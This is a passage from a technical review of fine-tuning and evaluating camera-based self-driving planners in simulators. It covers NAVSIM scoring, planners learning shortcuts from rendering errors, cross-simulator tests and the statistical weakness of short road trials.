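But a planner can still trade one subscore for another. When Zhu and colleagues rescored ReCogDrive-2B's navtest plans, they found that fine-tuning had raised its extended score from 0.834 to 0.854 but lowered direction compliance, lane keeping and history comfort. *GWMDriveVLA*, however, reports that fine-tuning lowered the same model's extended score. The difference is probably due to extended comfort, which Zhu and colleagues left out because it requires a second plan.

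### Starting from somewhere else

NAVSIM's second version also tests how well a planner drives after leaving the human's path. In the first stage, the planner makes a four-second plan from a recorded moment, and the other vehicles follow IDM. In the second, it plans again from several prepared starting points around where the human was after four seconds. These points lie up to 2 metres to either side and at 5-metre intervals along the road, with images rendered for each. The second-stage score is an average that gives most weight to the points closest to where the planner's first plan ended. A scene's final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

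This procedure predicts nuPlan's score for repeated replanning better than scoring a single plan does, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.83 across the same 83 planners. The comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, which nuPlan doesn't support, so it doesn't test those parts of the score. Cao and colleagues don't claim that the procedure's score correlates with driving on real roads.

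Zhu and colleagues ran the four fine-tuned planners through the full two-stage test, which has 450 recorded starting points and 5,462 synthetic ones.

| Planner | EPDMS before | EPDMS after | Extended comfort before | Extended comfort after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.278 | 0.270 | 0.764 | 0.329 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.263 | 0.255 | 0.769 | 0.204 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.303 | 0.306 | 0.813 | 0.342 |
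| NoRD | 0.178 | 0.257 | 0.604 | 0.653 |

The extended comfort figures are from the first stage. Only NoRD clearly improved overall. The overall changes for the other three are too small to distinguish from zero, although all stayed on the road more often and made more progress in both stages.

A fall in extended comfort, the subscore most sensitive to a planner that keeps revising its plans, probably explains much of the missing gain. On the same 450 scenes, these three planners had gained 6 to 8 points in single-plan rescoring without extended comfort. Extended comfort has an eighth of the weight, so its fall would lower the score by 5 to 7 points before the penalties apply. The two-stage test also used rendered images and reactive vehicles, which could explain some of the loss.

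Extended comfort's weight, an eighth of the total, may be too little to make planners consistent if they train on this score. On the benchmark's leaderboard in March 2026, the rule-based PDM-Closed had the highest total of the listed planners, 56.6 out of 100, but its extended comfort was only 36.0 in the first stage and 29.7 in the second. A network that receives only the car's own motion and the direction word scored 77.7 and 79.8 on extended comfort, despite a total of 14.1.

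Another possible repair is to change the training data. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) moved the car off its recorded path in simulation and let IDM vehicles respond. Either a similar human trajectory or PDM-Closed then demonstrated what to do next. Training on these examples together with real recordings raised planners' scores by up to 8.6 points on navhard and 2.9 on navtest.

Some of the navhard gain may come from the close resemblance between the training examples and the test. Both use Gaussian splatting and IDM traffic, and both shift the car sideways by up to 2 metres, in half-metre steps, and place it at 5-metre intervals along the road. The smaller gain on navtest is better evidence of improved driving because its scenes start from recorded positions and use real camera images.

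## Rendered images as a source of shortcuts

The argument's fourth premise, that the simulator matches the real car, applies to images as well as motion. A camera-based planner that replans during a simulated drive needs views from places the recording car never went, which software must generate. If errors in those images correlate with the right answer, the planner can learn to rely on the errors instead of the road. comma.ai, the company that develops openpilot, found that its planners did this. The problem does not affect ReCogDrive's fine-tuning, because NAVSIM's first version gives planners only recorded images.

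### Three ways to produce a missing view

Reprojection moves the pixels of a recorded image. Software estimates how far away each pixel's surface is, places that point in three dimensions, and computes where a camera at the new position would see it. For a pixel u at depth d, the new pixel is

**u′ ∝ K · (R · d · K⁻¹u + t)**

where K describes the camera's optics, and R and t are the rotation and shift between the recorded and new positions. If the camera only moves sideways, by t metres, the point shifts by f·t/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels.

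An error in depth therefore produces an error in the image that grows with the distance moved. Suppose f is 1,000 and a parked car is 20 metres away, but the software estimates 25. If the simulated car moves 1 metre sideways, the parked car should shift by 50 pixels but shifts by only 40. If the simulated car moves 10 centimetres, the error is 1 pixel, and on the recorded path it is zero.

Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, list further weaknesses of comma.ai's reprojection simulator. The software has to invent whatever an object hid from the recording camera. Reflections and lighting come out wrong, which is a major limitation at night. To limit such errors, the simulator typically stays within 4 metres of the recorded position. A car driving 1 metre per second slower than the recording reaches that limit after four seconds. According to comma.ai's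 *openpilot 0.11* release notes (2026), the limit made it hard to show planners how to speed up or slow down, and they did not reliably settle at a reasonable motorway speed.

Gaussian splatting models the whole scene as a set of blobs, then renders images from it. In *World Engine*, each blob has a position, an orientation, a size, an opacity, and a colour that varies with the viewing direction. Software adjusts the blobs until their rendered images match the recorded ones, using lidar measurements to help put them at the right depth. To render a new view, it projects the blobs onto the new image and blends them in order of depth. But the recorded images only constrain how the blobs look from the recorded path, so a blob at the wrong depth can look right from there and wrong from 3 metres to the side. Gao and colleagues say that RAD's rendering is weak for pedestrians, whose bodies change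 shape as they walk, for unrecorded views, and in low light.

A world model is a neural network that predicts what comes next from earlier frames and the car's motion. Some world models generate video, while latent ones can work with a compressed description of each frame instead of pixels. World models can depart much further from the recording. In an example from NVIDIA, its OmniDreams model shows a right turn at an intersection where the recorded car went straight. The network then has to generate the street around the corner without a recording of it.

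Errors also compound in world models. comma.ai trained its model to predict one step at a time, but in a simulated drive the model has to continue from frames it generated itself. Schäfer (2024), in *Autonomy*, writes that this can make simulations diverge, especially long ones.

### How comma.ai's planners learned to cheat

comma.ai trains its planners by imitation, but on situations that arise in a simulator. The simulator lets the car drift off the human driver's path and renders the view from its new position. The planner then has to predict a path that leads back to the human's.

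With reprojection, the image is free of distortion only when the simulated car is where the human driver's car was. The planner can therefore find the right answer either by inferring from the lanes and traffic where a person would drive, or by measuring how distorted the image is and in which direction, which is easier. Goff and colleagues report that some errors correlate with the difference between the simulated and recorded positions, and that planners exploit them to predict the next action.

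comma.ai had met the problem earlier, in a cruder simulator that warped each image as if the whole scene lay flat on the road. Planners trained there did well in the simulator. On a real road they failed to recover from their mistakes. A real camera image contains no warping, so the planners always predicted that the car was already on the ideal path, however far it had drifted.

This is a demonstrated case of simulator exploitation because the company saw both success in simulation and failure on the road and could trace them to the same cue. The company gives no failure rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

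### A limit of about 700 bits

comma.ai's remedy is to make the planner blind to the distortion instead of trying to remove it. One network turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and a smaller network plans from those features. In the company's original version of the method, the image network learned from real recordings and was then frozen, so that only the planning network learned in the simulator. Freezing it was not enough, because the features still contained information about the warping.

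The company therefore also limited how much information the features could carry. It first used a KL penalty on the features, which is different from the KL penalty in reward fine-tuning. Schäfer writes that in March 2021 the company used this method to release its first planner that could steer well without being told to stay between lane lines. Goff and colleagues instead add random noise to the features, which limits them to about 700 bits.

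Information theory shows how noise sets such a limit. If a feature has variance S and the added noise is normally distributed with variance N, the feature can carry at most

**½ · log₂(1 + S/N) bits**

A feature whose variance is three times that of the noise carries at most one bit, so 700 such features carry at most 700 bits. An uncompressed colour image of 128 by 256 pixels takes up about 786,000 bits.

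The limit alone would not hide the car's displacement, because fewer than seven bits are enough to give a sideways position to the nearest 10 centimetres anywhere within 4 metres of the recorded path. The method should work because the image network learns from real recordings, which contain no rendering errors. Describing such errors does not help the network during that training, and every bit used on them leaves less room for lanes, vehicles and traffic lights. By the time the planning network receives distorted images, the image network can no longer adapt to them.

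Some distortion may still affect the features in a recognisable way, so the remedy makes cheating harder but does not rule it out. A tight limit can also remove details that matter for safety, such as a distant cyclist. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the risk of cheating continued to limit how far the company could improve its planners.

### Lane-centring tests and road use

Goff and colleagues tested planners on 24 lane-centring scenarios. The planner trained only on recordings passed 5, while the one trained in the reprojection simulator and the one trained in a world model both passed all 24. This is strong evidence that practice in a simulator teaches a planner to recover from its own errors. The test does not measure how much the noise contributed, because it did not compare planners trained with and without the noise.

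Road use is better evidence that the planners were not relying on rendering errors. About 500 drivers used the simulator-trained planners in openpilot. A planner that depended on warped images would have drifted without correcting itself, as the early ones did, and drivers would soon have noticed. But openpilot is a driver-assistance system with a person ready to take over, so this use is weak evidence of how often the planners would crash on their own.

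The world model has to supply the correct path as well as the images, so it needs an extra input to be useful for this training. comma.ai gives it frames from later in the recording, a technique it calls future anchoring. The model then generates images and a path that lead the car back to where the human ended up. Without the later frames, the model has the same trouble recovering from a deviation as a planner trained only on recordings.

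By version 0.11, comma.ai was training its planner entirely on video generated by a world model with 2 billion parameters, which had learned from 2.5 million minutes of driving. The company argues that a planner will not learn shortcuts if it is smaller than its simulator, but offers no experiment to support this. Even a small network can detect a blur that always appears on the same side. The planner's size matters less than whether the simulator's errors follow a pattern related to the right answer. Schäfer makes the more modest claim that a generative simulator's errors are less predictable.

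Future anchoring might create a new shortcut. In one of comma.ai's examples, a traffic light turns green in the generated video to fit the later frames. If the model also adds subtler signs of what the recorded driver did next, a planner could learn to use them, though the company reports no such case.

### Would reward training find the same shortcut?

comma.ai's planners learned by imitation, with no reward, so their cheating does not prove that reward fine-tuning has the same effect. Imitation makes this shortcut especially attractive. The human's path determines the correct answer at every step, and training directly strengthens any feature that helps to predict it. With rewards, the planner first has to try plans that happen to make use of the errors, and those plans have to score higher than the others in their group.

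The planner still has an incentive to use this shortcut if the reward depends on the human's path. RAD penalises the car for straying too far from that path, so the planner could use blur that grows with distance from the path as a cue to turn back. A reward based only on collisions can create a similar incentive in replayed traffic, where the human's path is usually known to be safe.

RAD also lacks one of comma.ai's safeguards, because one of its image networks keeps learning from rendered images during reward fine-tuning. The parts that detect lanes and vehicles are frozen, however. Ending runs early discourages shortcuts by excluding the worst images, and so do the imitation steps on real recordings, where a cue that exists only in rendered images is useless. Gao and colleagues do not test whether their planner uses rendering errors, and a shortcut would still have worked in their reconstructed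 test scenes.

*World Engine* warns that its images degrade when the car moves far from the recording, and that the resulting artefacts "may affect policy learning", but it reports no experiment testing this.

Its results allow a rough check because its single-plan test uses recorded images and its replanning test uses rendered ones. On rare scenes, the full system's lead over the version trained with rewards on rare recordings was 0.6 points in the single-plan test and 7.3 in the replanning test. Learning to exploit rendering errors would produce this pattern, but so would getting better at replanning among reactive vehicles, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. However, the full system also gained nearly 13 points over the starting planner on recorded images, and rendering errors cannot explain that gain.

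### Staying where the simulation is reliable

*DreamerAD* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a planner with GRPO and a latent world model, and restricts the plans the planner can try. The planner proposes plans from recorded images, the world model predicts the compressed frames that would follow each plan, and another network scores them. Errors in the simulated frames therefore affect the planner's reward but not its camera input. A plan could earn a high reward because the predicted frames omit a collision it would cause.

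*DreamerAD* warns that world models trained on near-expert driving are prone to such false predictions when a plan departs far from the human's. The researchers filter a list of 8,192 trajectories, keeping those that end within 10 metres of the human's endpoint lengthwise, 5 metres sideways and 20 degrees in heading. They then choose 256 of these, spread evenly by sideways distance, and the planner draws its trial plans from that set.

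With this method, fine-tuning raised the extended NAVSIM score from 85.1 to 87.7. Two other ways of generating trial plans, which add randomness to the planner's output, reached 87.0 and 86.6. The researchers say the jerky plans from the method that scored 86.6 made the world model's false predictions worse. They may be right, but the differences in score are about as small as those between TransFuser's training runs, and jerky plans could be poor training material even with a perfect world model. The comparison does not show that any planner exploited the false predictions.

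The restriction also excludes some sensible plans. In the earlier braking example, the car is 16 metres behind its recorded position after four seconds. That is outside the 10-metre limit, so the planner could not try ordinary braking in a scene where the human didn't brake.

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids rendering images for most of its training. Its planner first converts camera images into a grid of features that represents the scene from above. The simulator shifts and rotates the grid from the recording to match the simulated car's position. This takes much less computation than rendering, but it assumes a level road and only works for planners that use such a grid. In one example, the researchers moved the car by more than 10 metres lengthwise and 2.4 metres sideways, and a frozen perception network still found lanes and vehicles in the right places.

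Shifting the grid removes errors in the pixels, but it cannot reveal what a parked van hid from the recording car. It also leaves a strip along the edge with no recorded data, and the planner could infer from the strip's width how far it is from the recorded position. Knowing how far ahead of that position it is would help the planner earn *RAD-2*'s efficiency reward, which is highest when the car covers 5 to 10 per cent more distance than the human did. *RAD-2* does not report whether the planner uses this cue.

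Researchers could test whether a planner responds to rendering errors by using two recordings of the same street, driven along different paths. They would render the view from the same position using each recording, with the same traffic. The road would be the same but the rendering errors would differ, so a planner that made clearly different plans would be responding to the errors.

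## Tests outside the training simulator

A planner that gained points from one simulator's errors should lose some of them in a test without those errors. Suppose researchers fine-tune a planner in one simulator and test it in a second, whose error is e₂. The gain in the second simulator is

**Ĵ₂(π₁) − Ĵ₂(π₀) = [J(π₁) − J(π₀)] + [e₂(π₁) − e₂(π₀)]**

If the second simulator's errors are unrelated to the first's, the last bracket should average about zero, and the second simulator gives a fair estimate of the real gain. But if both simulators replay recorded traffic, the same errors can raise both scores.

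| Test | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New scenes in the training simulator | Overfitting to the training scenes | The simulator's own errors |
| Another simulator | Errors that only the first simulator has | Errors the two have in common, such as replayed traffic |
| A production test system | Delays on the car's own computer, reliance on one controller | Errors in simulated traffic and rendered images |
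| Public roads | All of the above | Rare failures, unless the test is very long |

### New scenes in the training simulator

In NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), teams submitted camera-based planners and the organisers ran them on private scenes. One track, PAI, uses drives from nine countries, and the other is based on nuPlan. The planners replan from rendered images, but other road users follow their recorded movements, so the challenge can't measure how a planner performs when traffic reacts to it. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from its route. Otherwise the score depends on progress relative to the human driver.

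The organisers found mistakes in their scorer during the competition. At first it didn't check for road departures on the nuPlan track, so fine-tuning a planner on that version would have done little to teach it to stay on the road. The scorer also failed some cars for leaving the route when they hadn't. The organisers corrected the scorer and re-evaluated earlier entries.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AXE*, describe a PAI entry that used reward fine-tuning. Their planner ranks 8,192 fixed trajectories and follows the best one. After imitation learning they froze its 48.3 million parameters and used PPO to train about half a million added ones in AlpaSim. The reward at each step is

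**r = RC · LD − Cor − T**

RC is route completion and LD is sideways alignment, both between 0 and 1. Cor penalises the car for being 1 to 4 metres off to the side. T is 1 if the car collides or leaves the road, either of which also ends the run. The KL penalty has a weight β of 0.02, so in the closed-form solution for a single decision, 0.1 of extra reward would multiply a trajectory's odds by e⁵, or about 150.

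PPO took 34.5 hours on eight graphics processors. It made 12 passes through 2,202 scenes, then five more through the 894 scenes in which the planner sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Lim and colleagues report no score with or without this stage, so its effect is unknown. They list 1,761 scenes for training and 441 for validation, which add up to 2,202, so PPO seems to have used all the validation scenes too. *Argus* (2026) and other studies report results on those 441 scenes because the PAI track releases no test scenes, but AXE's planner seems to have already trained on them.

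The winner of the nuPlan track used no reinforcement learning. In *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) added rules to a public planner released by the research group KE:SAI, one of the organisers, and left its weights unchanged. The winning version keeps a stopped car still until the vehicle ahead has moved away, and replaces plans that would leave the detected road. On the 1,000 hidden scenes, these rules raised the average score from 0.92 to 0.97 and the distance between at-fault incidents from 0.83 to 1.77 kilometres.

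The final ranking, which uses a capability score fitted to all entries at once, is less informative. The winner scored 2,573 and the planner without rules scored 2,444, but the 95 per cent intervals for the team's entries are about 300 points wide. Shu and colleagues obtained clearer evidence by comparing a fuller version, with a retrained trajectory decoder, against the original planner on the same 3,625 validation scenes. Scenes with a road departure or at-fault collision fell from 103 to 45, but at-fault collisions alone fell only from 11 to 7.

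*Lao Siji* came third on the PAI track's private leaderboard. It used DAgger, so its result isn't evidence for reward fine-tuning either, but its ablations show what practice in the simulator fixed. On 433 test scenes, which the team also used to choose its settings, openpilot as shipped scored zero in 247. Training on recordings reduced this to 91, and practice in AlpaSim then reduced it to about 35. Front collisions stayed at about 15 throughout the practice stage, but rose to 76 when the team removed a hand-written rule that slows the car behind other vehicles. The practice mainly taught the planner to stay on the road and follow its route, which is unsurprising because the training never gave it a target for slowing down.

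### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Testing on Bench2Drive is a bigger change from NAVSIM than testing on new scenes. Planners drive 220 short routes in CARLA, replanning as they go, among vehicles that react to them. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. The factor for hitting a vehicle is 0.6, so a car that finishes its route but hits one vehicle scores 60 out of 100.

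Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for eight methods with scores on both benchmarks. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

**ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))**

where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. Three methods keep the same rank, four move by one place and one moves by two. The sum of d² is therefore 8, and ρ is 1 − 48/504, or 0.90.

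The subscores predict the driving score less well. The correlation is 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for collisions. With eight methods, the 95 per cent interval for the collision correlation is very roughly −0.4 to 0.9, and leaving out SafeDrive would raise the correlation to 0.67. The methods' collision subscores also range only from 97.8 to 99.5. The study therefore gives little evidence that a better collision subscore means safer driving elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the subscore is useless.

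SafeDrive has the best subscores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. It ranks third on PDMS but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to cautious driving, which they say Bench2Drive penalises. But they also say that the version of the driving score they used measures slow driving separately, as efficiency, and the two methods that overtook SafeDrive made less progress than it did on NAVSIM. Repeated runs of one planner can differ by about 5 points, less than SafeDrive's deficits of 7 and 9 points, so the drop remains largely unexplained.

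Even if scores on the two benchmarks correlated perfectly across the eight methods, that would not show that training on PDMS improves driving. The methods differ in their networks, sensors and training data, and a network with better perception will tend to score higher on both benchmarks, whether or not it was trained on either score. Reward fine-tuning, by contrast, keeps the network's design and raises PDMS directly, either by improving the driving or by exploiting errors.

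Suppose PDMS is the sum of a planner's skill and the points it gains from simulator errors. If skill varies between methods with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the error points vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between PDMS and skill is 0.95. Even then, fine-tuning one planner could add 3 points through simulator errors alone. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that the relationship within one family of networks could be stronger or weaker than the one between families, and they call their study purely correlational.

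A direct test would run the same planner in Bench2Drive before and after fine-tuning on PDMS. This is awkward because many published planners need separately tuned weights for each benchmark (KE:SAI, *Learning to Drive in a Day*, 2026).

### From NAVSIM to rendered streets

*Lao Siji* compares planners with the same weights on NAVSIM and in three simulators that render reconstructed streets. The AlpaSim and HUGSIM scores run from 0 to 1, and the others from 0 to 100.

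| Planner | NAVSIM (PDMS) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| KE:SAI's planner | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot as shipped | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |

AutoVLA, which was fine-tuned with trajectory scores as rewards, scores well on NAVSIM but fails 299 of the 433 AlpaSim scenes. The table has no results for AutoVLA before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether the rewards made it worse. Unfamiliar cameras and rendered images may account for many of the failures. The two planners that were trained in AlpaSim had an advantage there.

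The advantage of fine-tuned planners partly carries over to other simulators. Lao Siji's post-training also raised openpilot's scores on HUGSIM and Odyssey, although it used neither simulator. Much of the gain comes from teaching openpilot, a lane-keeping system, to follow a route, which it did not do before. Also, 68 of Odyssey's 100 routes share recordings with the scenes used in post-training, so Odyssey is not entirely new to the planner.

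Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested one basic skill, turning at a junction, on 269 turns from AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey. For the four released planners with a NAVSIM score, 86 to 95 per cent of plans for turns succeeded on NAVSIM. When the same planners drove the test turns, replanning as they went, they passed between 9 and 68 per cent, depending on the planner and the simulator. The rule for passing was stricter on NAVSIM, so stricter marking can't explain the drop.

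At-fault collisions with other vehicles account for only about a tenth of the failed turns. More often, the car left the road or hit something beside it after small heading errors grew inside the junction. To test whether these errors caused the failures, the researchers rotated each plan in 71 failed turns to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2 degrees. The car then finished 36 of the turns without incident. With rotations of the same size in a random direction, it finished only 3.

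Single-plan rewards are poorly suited to fixing this weakness, because the planner never has to correct its own errors. A planner could reach a near-perfect PDMS and still make wide turns.

Planners improve when they train in the states that their own driving produces. After both stages of training, the share of turns that openpilot passed rose from 19 to 76 per cent on AlpaSim, from 11 to 56 per cent on Odyssey and from 3 to 47 per cent on HUGSIM. Leaving out the examples from the planner's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in each simulator. These examples came with corrected paths instead of rewards, so the result supports repeated replanning in training regardless of the learning method.

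Five planners in the study each have a benchmark on which their developers trained them or reported results. They passed an average of 64 per cent of turns on that benchmark and 36 per cent on the other two. This gap may come from selection as well as training, because developers can choose the version that does best on that benchmark without training on its scenes.

In a later experiment in *LaWanle*, further training on specially designed recovery examples seemed to improve turns on Odyssey by 8 or 9 percentage points. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers compared the result with a planner that had continued ordinary training for the same number of steps. Reward fine-tuning also adds training steps, so any comparison between a fine-tuned planner and its starting version should include a third version that received the same amount of extra training without the reward.

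The best evidence that reward-trained driving can carry over to another simulator comes from planners that learned from scratch. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues trained agents by self-play on CARLA's maps, without any recorded driving. The agents came close to the best results on other planning benchmarks with no further training. *DriveZero*, whose camera planner learned from a PPO-trained teacher, reports the best results to date on HUGSIM. But both projects trained with traffic that reacts, at least in part, so neither shows that gains from training with replayed traffic alone would transfer as well.

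### Huawei's production test system

*World Engine* applied its method to Huawei's driver-assistance system, which is installed in more than a million vehicles. The starting planner had learned from over 80,000 hours of driving, far more than the planner in the nuPlan comparison had. Post-training mixed one million generated clips with five million clips of ordinary driving.

The researchers tested both versions on Huawei's quality-assurance platform. It feeds rendered sensor data to the computer used in production cars, so delays in computing a plan can affect the driving. Each test lasts about 20 seconds, and together the tests cover roughly 3,000 kilometres of eventful driving.

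| Test cases | Type of failure | Reduction after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 643 rare cut-ins | Cut-in collisions | 45.5% |
| 643 rare cut-ins | Time-to-collision events | 13.4% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collisions at intersections | 24.1% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists | 15.8% |
| 10,986 common cases | Collisions with static objects | 20.0% |
| 10,986 common cases | Collisions with moving road users | 13.2% |

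The reduction in common cases matters most for everyday safety, and it is much smaller than the headline figure for cut-ins. The reliability of these percentages depends on the number of collisions behind them. A 45.5 per cent reduction in cut-in collisions could mean a fall from 11 to 6, which chance could easily explain, or from 110 to 60, which it almost certainly could not. It is still reassuring that all six measures improved.

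The results also show that the gain can persist when the test system changes. This is valuable because, in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, three planners' gains became losses under a different execution interface. But the production platform still renders its sensor data, and if it shares traffic models or rendering software with the training simulator, it will also share their errors.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either. Post-training used 15,000 processor-hours beyond the original 40,000 and a new mixture of scenes, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training or the rarer examples. World Engine's method also uses traffic that reacts, so good results on Huawei's platform are not evidence for fine-tuning in replayed traffic alone.

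### Two hundred kilometres in Shanghai

The researchers then drove both versions on public roads in Shanghai, with minimal processing between the planner's output and the car's controls. They covered a 65-kilometre route, mostly urban motorways and elevated roads, twice by day, and a 70-kilometre route through town and residential streets once at night. The safety driver never had to take over from the post-trained planner in about 200 kilometres, and had to take over from the starting planner once.

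That one happened when a driver in the next lane began to merge, unaware of the test car approaching from behind. The starting planner tried to accelerate instead of yielding, so the other driver abruptly gave up the lane change. A replayed vehicle would have kept merging. The post-trained planner later handled a similar cut-in smoothly, but the two planners didn't face the same driver at the same distance and speed.

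*World Engine* concludes that its safety improvements transfer to the road, but 200 kilometres is far too short to establish this. If disengagements happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of none in D kilometres is

**P(0) = e^(−λD)**

The 95 per cent upper bound on the post-trained planner's disengagement rate is the rate at which it would have a 5 per cent chance of driving 200 kilometres without a disengagement. Setting e^(−200λ) to 0.05 gives λ = 0.015 per kilometre, or one disengagement every 67 kilometres. The post-trained planner's result is therefore compatible with a rate three times the one observed for the starting planner. The starting planner had one disengagement in 200 kilometres, which gives a 95 per cent interval from one every 36 kilometres to one every 7,900.

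The comparison between the planners is just as weak. If they were equally safe and drove equally far, a single disengagement would have a 50 per cent chance of happening to the starting planner. If post-training had halved the disengagement rate, that chance would be 67 per cent, which is hardly different. If the starting planner averages one disengagement every 200 kilometres, there is a 37 per cent chance that it would have none in a second 200-kilometre trial.

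If the post-trained planner had no disengagements, the starting planner would need at least six over the same distance for the difference to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold in a two-sided test. At one disengagement every 200 kilometres, the starting planner would need about 1,200 kilometres to produce six. A more realistic trial would allow for disengagements by both planners. Each would then need to drive about 9,000 kilometres for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the starting planner's rate.

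Even these distances are optimistic, because traffic and weather vary from day to day, so drives on the same day are not fully independent. A safety driver who knows which version is in control may also intervene sooner with one than the other. Crashes are much rarer than disengagements. A planner would have to drive 300,000 kilometres without a crash to show with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes less than once every 100,000 kilometres.

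There appears to be no larger published road comparison of one planner before and after reward fine-tuning. comma.ai's simulator-trained planners have been used much more on roads, but they learned by imitation. The organisers of the AlpaSim challenge may eventually supply some of the missing evidence. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) describes plans for real-world tests with a research vehicle, partly to study sensor noise and calibration.
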